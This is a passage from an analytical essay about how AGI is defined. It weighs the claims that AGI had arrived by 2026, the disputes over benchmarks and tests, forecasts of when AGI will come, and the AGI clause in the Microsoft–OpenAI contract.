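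Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as contested as AGI and even harder to test. They would rely on democratic debate to decide what it means, but a parliament could use the same process to define AGI for a particular law. Their case is stronger for everyday research, because a team that wants to detect tumours earlier can measure its progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

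## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Several prominent people claimed in 2026 that AGI already existed. The most detailed argument appeared in *Nature* in February. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the best large language models were generally intelligent by reasonable standards. It was an invited comment and did not report new experiments. Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

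They don't set an exact threshold for general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their view that any such threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a human being clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

### The argument from behaviour

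Their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do every mental task.
2. General intelligence therefore requires breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them), but not perfection. Nor does it require a body, independent goals or a brain like ours.
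3. We judge whether other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. The best language models show at least as much breadth and depth as we ask of people.
5. So they have general intelligence.

Anyone who argues that AGI has arrived but sets no threshold for it has to show that language models are clear cases of AGI, not borderline ones. Chen and colleagues offer three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California.

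| Tier | Evidence | Do the best models reach it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people reach it |

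The evidence for the lowest tier includes a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. Turing's game has two hidden players, so a perfect imitation would win only about half the time. A rate of 73% suggests that the judges were looking for the wrong signs of humanity.

The expert tier is more impressive, but it casts doubt on the third premise. A gold medal in a mathematics olympiad is good evidence that a teenager is broadly intelligent because human abilities tend to be correlated. Machine abilities are less correlated, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. The same behaviour can therefore be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person, and asking for more evidence from the machine is not necessarily prejudice.

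Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. One is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story points out that they informally define AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and that controlling a body is arguably one of those tasks. Another reader, Will Conner, replies that Hawking did have a body, and suggests that what matters is adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. But ARC-AGI-3, whose games respond to every move, shows that a model can do that without a body.

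On autonomy, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner finds this too hasty, because forming new goals in new situations is plausibly part of general intelligence. The analogy shows that a system can be clever without having its own goals, but it doesn't show that such a system can do almost every mental task a person can, since deciding what to work on is one of those tasks.

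The choice of definition matters most in judging how Chen and colleagues answer the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good a player as one who took a single year. But by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so anyone who accepts that definition has to reject the reply, even if they agree with Chen and colleagues about what the models can do.

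### Did the comment redefine AGI?

*Nature* later published replies, including a short one by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, especially unfamiliar ones, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high scores on tests.

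The history of the term doesn't fully support Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was about doing the work of a human mind in industry and war. Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, is close to the one Chen and colleagues start from. The formal measure from Legg and Hutter, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as an original standard, rewards success across many environments but scores only behaviour. It therefore supports their demand for flexibility but not their complaint that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

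Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument about benchmarks. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar data, so a model that scores well may not do as well on slightly different problems. They cite medical research in which models stayed accurate without key information, yet their performance became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the facts it needs must be relying on something else, perhaps clues in the wording.

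They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Productivity growth is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on how many firms use a technology and how well they use it.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' deeper objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

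Their most relevant evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts using different criteria. When evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. But because overconfidence is a behaviour, a test that covered uncertain cases and recorded confidence would have revealed this difference without anyone inspecting the mechanism. The study therefore supports broadening behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

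In a second letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) calls the symmetry between people and language models "fictitious". Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from observing people. Language models, however, were built by engineers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without supposing that they are intelligent.

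This argument is flawed because having a mechanism doesn't rule out being intelligent. If biologists explained the brain completely, people would still be intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a model also leaves a lot unexplained, just as knowing that natural selection favoured people who survived and had children doesn't explain how a person does algebra. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original comment, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

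Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who replied on Daily Nous, uses an older thought experiment about a look-up table that contains a suitable reply to every message anyone could type. The table would converse perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. It could never exist, because with 30 characters to choose from there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but argues that if an unintelligent thing could, even in principle, produce the right output, then intelligence can't consist in the output.

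As a point about the meaning of "intelligence", that seems right. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and an impossible machine is a weak alternative explanation for how real ones behave. Maudlin's other example is more damaging to their argument. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, anyone who knows that a model was trained on a large share of the internet has good reason to doubt that it worked out an answer for itself. Testing the model on unpublished problems can reduce that doubt.

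### Whether the question makes sense

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment in *Nature*, objects more to the comment's question than to its answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also says that the term AGI brings to mind science-fiction robots, while "general intelligence" alone does not.

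Some readers of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, doubt that there is a definite thing to assess. One asks whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" refers to GPT-5 in general or to GPT-5 in a particular conversation. People are easier to count because they have separate bodies. An examiner can avoid this ambiguity by specifying a model, its harness and the period of the test, though a different choice might produce a different verdict.

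Another reader objects that comparing language models' answers with ours ignores the models' resources, since they have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The reader likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is strongest against claims that a machine's intelligence is like ours, but an employer or a general may care about little beyond what the machine can do.

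If the question of whether AGI has arrived is badly posed, a confident no is as mistaken as a confident yes. This is a problem for critics who say both that AGI has no clear meaning and that it is far off.

### What would change each side's mind

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they think the models only recombine patterns from their training data. If so, the models should fail on truly new problems. Consistent failure on such problems would count heavily against Chen and colleagues because it would make their fourth premise false. They have already rejected several other kinds of counter-evidence, including slow learning, a lack of independent goals, and false statements, which they note people also make.

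Quattrociocchi and colleagues list what they think current systems lack, including persistent goals, reasoning over long projects, reliability under uncertainty and transfer between fields without special tuning. A system that clearly had all of these would answer most of their case. But they also say that behaviour alone can't reveal the underlying process, so they would still need to explain what evidence about that process would satisfy them.

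Vannacci does state a condition, which is that the system's behaviour must go beyond what its known mechanism can fully explain. A machine whose physical parts determine how it works could never meet this condition, however capable it became. Maudlin is equally firm that no output would be enough by itself to show intelligence, though he would find the inference more plausible for a living thing, even a silicon-based alien.

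Marcus has also committed to a test that a machine could pass. Before Astra existed, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, published a list of ten tasks, and they count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He suggested that people looking back in a few years might name Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In an interview, he went further, saying he personally thought "we're there".

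Earlier in the year, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI to remain uneven but to manage almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Astra's many failures on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench are reason to doubt that it meets that standard. People might fail many of those tasks too, but Brockman was describing a system with few gaps, not one that beats an average person.

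In a post on 6 September, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the text, in which he also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that trained Astra and says 400,000 more are coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

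Huang had made a similar announcement in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). He defined AGI then as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, even if the business soon "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%.

This standard is much weaker than any of the main definitions, and an agent could meet it by luck. If each of 100,000 agents had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hit, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%, even if none of them was any good at business. Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar test in September (Fortune, 2026). Luria, whom the magazine interviewed about Nvidia's shares, thought Astra could theoretically build such a company but called the idea hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

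TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang had recently treated the term AGI as effectively meaningless. Sam Altman had also called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Huang's company, Nvidia, profits when AI companies buy more processors. This commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but it makes a stated definition and a test by outsiders more important, and his post included neither.

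### The replies to Brockman and Huang

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published four days after Huang's post, tries to supply the missing tests. It compares Astra with a long list of tests researchers have proposed, including Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. The report concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

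The comparison also has many gaps. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to converse at least as well, but that is an inference. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its test scores included 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. Without results from a chosen comparison group of people, neither score shows whether Astra matches human performance.

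Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then pointed to the ten tasks, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. A system needs to complete only eight tasks, so it could skip two of those harder ones. If there are three or more, even a machine as capable as an educated adult might fail. The charge is less convincing because Marcus and Brundage had fixed the list beforehand, but having two standards leaves it unclear which one an AGI must meet.

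Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding such things would show that Astra doesn't match people at everything, but it could still match them at most things, which is all that Morris and colleagues require.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks there is no stable definition or measure for judging it. That is a good reason to reject a confident announcement of AGI, but strictly it supports withholding a verdict on Astra rather than denying that it qualifies. The even higher ARC-AGI-3 scores reported for newer models in December don't resolve her objection, because that test can't confirm AGI either.

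### One claim under five kinds of definition

In June, before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones tried to show exactly how the verdict depends on the definition. The framework, DAF-AGI, applies several families of definition to the same claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual mental tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of a common argument from 2023 to 2025, not a quotation.

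Each family of definitions first receives a low, partial or high mark on five criteria: whether the definition can become a clear test, requires breadth, specifies the standard for comparison, takes an explicit position on autonomy, and keeps its rules stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict and who may change the rules.

| Family | Clear test | Breadth | Standard for comparison | Does it certify the claim? |
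|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | It can, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Replacement of paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Can't say without evidence that machines have replaced workers |
| Levels of ability | Partial | High | Partial | No, the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | High | High | High | No, because of serious gaps such as memory |
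| Efficiency in learning new skills | High | High | High | No, because of poor results on unfamiliar puzzles |

A sixth position, which holds that AGI has no single proper definition, declines to give a verdict at all.

Comparing a machine with a "well-educated adult" can mean comparing them on a list of chosen tasks or across the adult's whole range of abilities. The evidence for the claim that AGI has arrived comes from the first comparison, which is easier, but the claim is persuasive partly because it implies the second. A machine can outperform an educated adult on the chosen tasks without matching the adult's whole range of abilities.

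The marks themselves deserve less confidence, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone. The first family's low marks are also partly due to the version scored, a simplified one that Aguilera Briones constructed without a fixed set of tasks. A defender could specify a broad set of tasks in advance and get better marks.

Aguilera Briones also anticipates the reply that the stricter definitions set the bar too high, and that it is perverse to demand a humanlike memory from a system that can already do most of an educated adult's paid work. The framework doesn't refute this reply but classifies it as an argument about which definition should have authority. Under the framework, supporters of the reply should make that argument openly and declare their own interests.

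Some of the evidence is already out of date. The verdict on learning relied on the best entry in a 2025 contest, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Claude Opus 5 later scored 90.4% on that test. A verdict on Astra based on ARC-AGI-3 would depend on the harness.

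## Forecasts and a contract that depended on the definition

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive, or signs a contract that changes when it does, must first decide what counts as AGI. Median forecasts published in 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2098, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped a contract term that had made Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had been reached.

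### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Both require a single unified system, so a collection of programs with different strengths would not meet the conditions.

| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
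| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
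| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware |

The harder question has become slightly easier, though its name is the same. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, preserves an older wording that required both a 90% average and at least 75% in every field of knowledge. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the 90% average remained.

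These conditions are specific enough for strangers to bet on, but they cover only a few abilities. A system could meet all four in either column and still be unable to run a shop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), considers Metaculus's standard lower than many common definitions of AGI. The standard may still be too high in requiring skill at robotics. The forum post *Forecasting AGI* argues that an AI could transform the world without it.

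Some conditions have little to do with ability. One version of the weaker question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A current language model was very probably trained on more than that, so on a strict reading it would fail however good it was at mathematics.

Any of three events can settle the harder question: a demonstration that one system meets every condition, a "confident credible statement" from its developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A developer could therefore settle it without a public test if people found the statement credible.

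In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. A year earlier, a copy of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave 17 October 2027 and June 2033, respectively. The gap between the two dates shrank from more than five years to just over three.

For the weaker question, forecasters put about a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their answers. Others may have believed that a qualifying system existed but that nobody had yet run all the tests on it.

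Metaculus users also expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first "general" AI. The comparison is rough because different people answered each question and medians don't simply add up. Still, the order is strange. The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari may partly explain it, since a machine could be superhuman at mental work and still be clumsy with small parts.

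### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, and they answered in April and May 2026. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

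- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies several things that the Charter leaves open, including the comparison group, the date of the comparison and whether physical work counts. A footnote instead describes the target as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than 95% of professionals would meet the main definition's standard of skill but not the footnote's.

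The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Because the forecast is conditional, an expert who accepts both median figures should give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). An overall chance of 50% would require a conditional chance of 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

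Relying on a vote adds another source of delay. If a system met the definition in 2045 but half the panel doubted the evidence until 2050, the later date would count.

### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, using two descriptions of machines that outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording for the 2023 survey. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

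For both questions, respondents had to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Year of answers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
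| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on AI Impacts' latest survey. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. About 10% of those invited responded. People at leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts found researchers through journals and conferences where those companies now publish less.

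The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task in a surgeon's job could do the job, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people continuing in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. The first explanation holds only if respondents overlooked the instruction about jobs in which being human is an advantage.

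Grace and colleagues don't know the cause either. They point out that before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is especially hard to automate could easily have led them to give a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

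Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's instruction to ignore adoption. At one point they also describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, a much easier standard from an older survey. Language models drafted most of the RAND review and researchers then checked it, but people can easily make the same mistakes when one label has had several definitions.

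### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecast | Date of answers | Median date |
|---|---|---:|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | October 2026 | 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

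Measuring how much definitions matter would require asking the same people about all five in the same month. Nobody has done this, but some narrower comparisons are possible.

Grace and colleagues gave many of their questions to random subsets of the researchers, so the groups asked about tasks and about occupations should have had similar beliefs about AI. The 69-year gap between their answers in 2023 must then come mostly from the questions. Since the two definitions imply nearly the same date, the gap is better evidence of how strongly the wording and order of questions affect answers about the distant future than of any effect of the definitions themselves.

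Even with the same definition, forecasts changed with the format of the question. Some respondents gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which people often cite as a dramatic change of opinion.

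Changing beliefs about progress account for much of the movement in Metaculus forecasts, where the definition has stayed nearly the same. The median for the harder question was about 2070 in 2020. It had fallen to 2031 by December 2024, rose to 2033 the following October, and fell to 2030 a year later. Changes in who takes part may explain some of this, but forecasters who publish their own dates changed them in a similar pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that nearly all the forecasters it tracked moved their dates later or left them unchanged in 2025, and that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

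People can also disagree after reading the same definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, and 4% thought it could never exist. The sample was small, and "a wide range" and "well-trained" can be interpreted differently.

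Definitions also don't explain all the differences between groups' forecasts. High-level machine intelligence seems harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, because it covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave it an earlier date, 2042 compared with 2050 for the Institute's AGI, even though they answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. The Institute's definition is stricter in requiring a commercial product that beats the top tenth of professionals, but the comparison still suggests that the two groups differ in their beliefs or in how they respond to surveys.

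The 20-year gap between Metaculus's harder question and the Institute's panel is probably due more to definitions. The Institute's superforecasters, who are probably more like Metaculus users than the AI experts are, also gave a date in the late 2040s. But they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. They apparently think such a system would still be far from beating leading professionals in every office occupation.

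All these groups may be wrong about the pace of progress. The Institute's median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. Being an AI researcher doesn't necessarily help with such forecasts. As 80,000 Hours notes, someone can publish papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging broad trends.

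### Transformative AI

Some forecasters have tried to avoid these difficulties by forecasting something other than AGI. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later proposed three levels of transformation, partly because AI might greatly affect society without reaching human-level mental abilities.

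This definition avoids arguments about which humans to compare a system with, or whether one program must do everything. A collection of narrow systems that transformed the economy would qualify, but a highly capable system that changed nothing would not. The definition also includes significance, which people have to argue for separately under most definitions of AGI.

Nobody can test in a laboratory whether a new model meets a definition based on economic growth. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration in growth as the standard. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would have to grow by 30%, doubling in under three years instead of about 23. A government that waited for statisticians to confirm this would have little time left to prepare.

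The date would also depend on how quickly people adopt the technology. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI might spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it starts to change society measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

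The Metaculus users who answered questions about life after AGI also seem to separate AGI from transformation. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but far below a tenfold acceleration. Only 35 people answered, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expect.

To date transformative AI, forecasters usually have to use a stand-in that is easier to measure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, for example, estimated when enough computing power would be available to match anchors such as the estimated capacity of the human brain. It gave a median of around 2050, and analyses with newer data give about 2030. Both dates depend on whether that much computing power would be enough to produce transformative AI, which forecasters can't determine from the trend in computing power.

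### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a narrower milestone called the *automated coder*, a system that could do all the coding work at a leading AI company. The milestone matters to the group because such a system could speed up the development of its successors.

To forecast its arrival, the group extrapolates a measured trend and estimates the value at which coding would be fully automated. One method uses time horizons, the length of task a system can complete, and another uses coding uplift, how much more programmers get done with AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the required value as much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons, because it is hard to say whether replacing a programmer requires a system that can complete month-long tasks or year-long ones.

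The forecasters each assign weights to three such methods, and their model combines the results. Their dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary pause could delay the real dates. They also judge that progress has been 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after its starting point would happen about 2.2 to 2.9 years after it.

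An automated coder is easier to recognise than an AGI because it does one kind of work, and a company could check whether its human programmers still contribute anything. Outsiders would find this much harder to check, since most of the evidence is inside the company. The milestone also leaves out other parts of AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and it doesn't indicate when machines could do a nurse's or lawyer's job. The AI Futures Project still uses a separate milestone for systems that match the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so the automated coder adds a clearer step towards something like AGI, which still has to be defined.

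Sarma and colleagues conclude more generally that governments should track several indicators at once, and suggest time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and AI researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. They argue that combining imperfect signals is better than relying on a single definitive measure. They cite exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

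They would also match each decision to suitable evidence. Safety measures would depend on what systems can do, while policies for workers could depend on changes in jobs and productivity. Governments would reconsider their plans if, for example, AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automated more than half of AI research. Such triggers are also hard to define, since someone must decide what counts as half of AI research. But a mistake about one trigger need not affect every policy at once, as a mistake about whether AGI has arrived could.

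### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was achieved. The public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's Charter, was systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the 2019 announcement did not say who would decide whether it had been met.

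OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration because it would regain control of its most valuable technology, while a late one would let Microsoft keep selling products based on OpenAI's models for longer. A dispute about whether "most" work meant most tasks or most wages could therefore have been worth billions of dollars. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computing power, so it had a practical reason not to declare AGI on weak evidence.

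In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

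This is a poor definition of intelligence, because a narrow system could meet it by dominating one profitable market, and a system that matched people at every mental task could fail it if competitors forced its price down. It makes much more sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had the means to pay early investors everything they were due. The definition also made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early, though someone would still have had to judge whether a system was *able* to earn the money before it had done so.

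The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, as part of an agreement that let OpenAI become a for-profit business. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would keep the exclusive right to offer direct access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

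The panel protected Microsoft from a self-interested declaration by OpenAI, and it could have made OpenAI's case more credible if Microsoft objected. But Microsoft couldn't start the process, and the independent experts would still have needed a definition to apply. The research rights had a fixed end date, so they would expire even if the experts never agreed.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, they removed the AGI condition. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement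 Again*, both take that phrase to mean that AGI no longer affects the deal.

A dispute about cloud computing, rather than intelligence, apparently led to the new terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI wanted to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, and that Microsoft thought this might break their contract. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share (previously 20%) of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and a declaration of AGI can't end Microsoft's licence early.

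Foley quotes analysts who see other advantages for Microsoft, including less pressure from regulators and less dependence on a single AI supplier. Microsoft had begun working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI both gave something up, but the new terms use dates, a percentage and a cap, which accountants can check without deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

Brockman's remarks about Astra in September 2026 therefore had no effect on Microsoft's licence. Under the terms in force six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI from OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and the panel's confirmation would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

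## The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Microsoft and OpenAI found that they could do business without deciding what counts as AGI. A year earlier, in May 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that nobody else needed to decide either. They were responding to claims that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. They argued that if AGI is as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when somebody has built it, so the usual reply to such claims, that nobody agrees on a definition, misses the point.

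Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A milestone worth planning around must be observable, and reaching it must have prompt effects.
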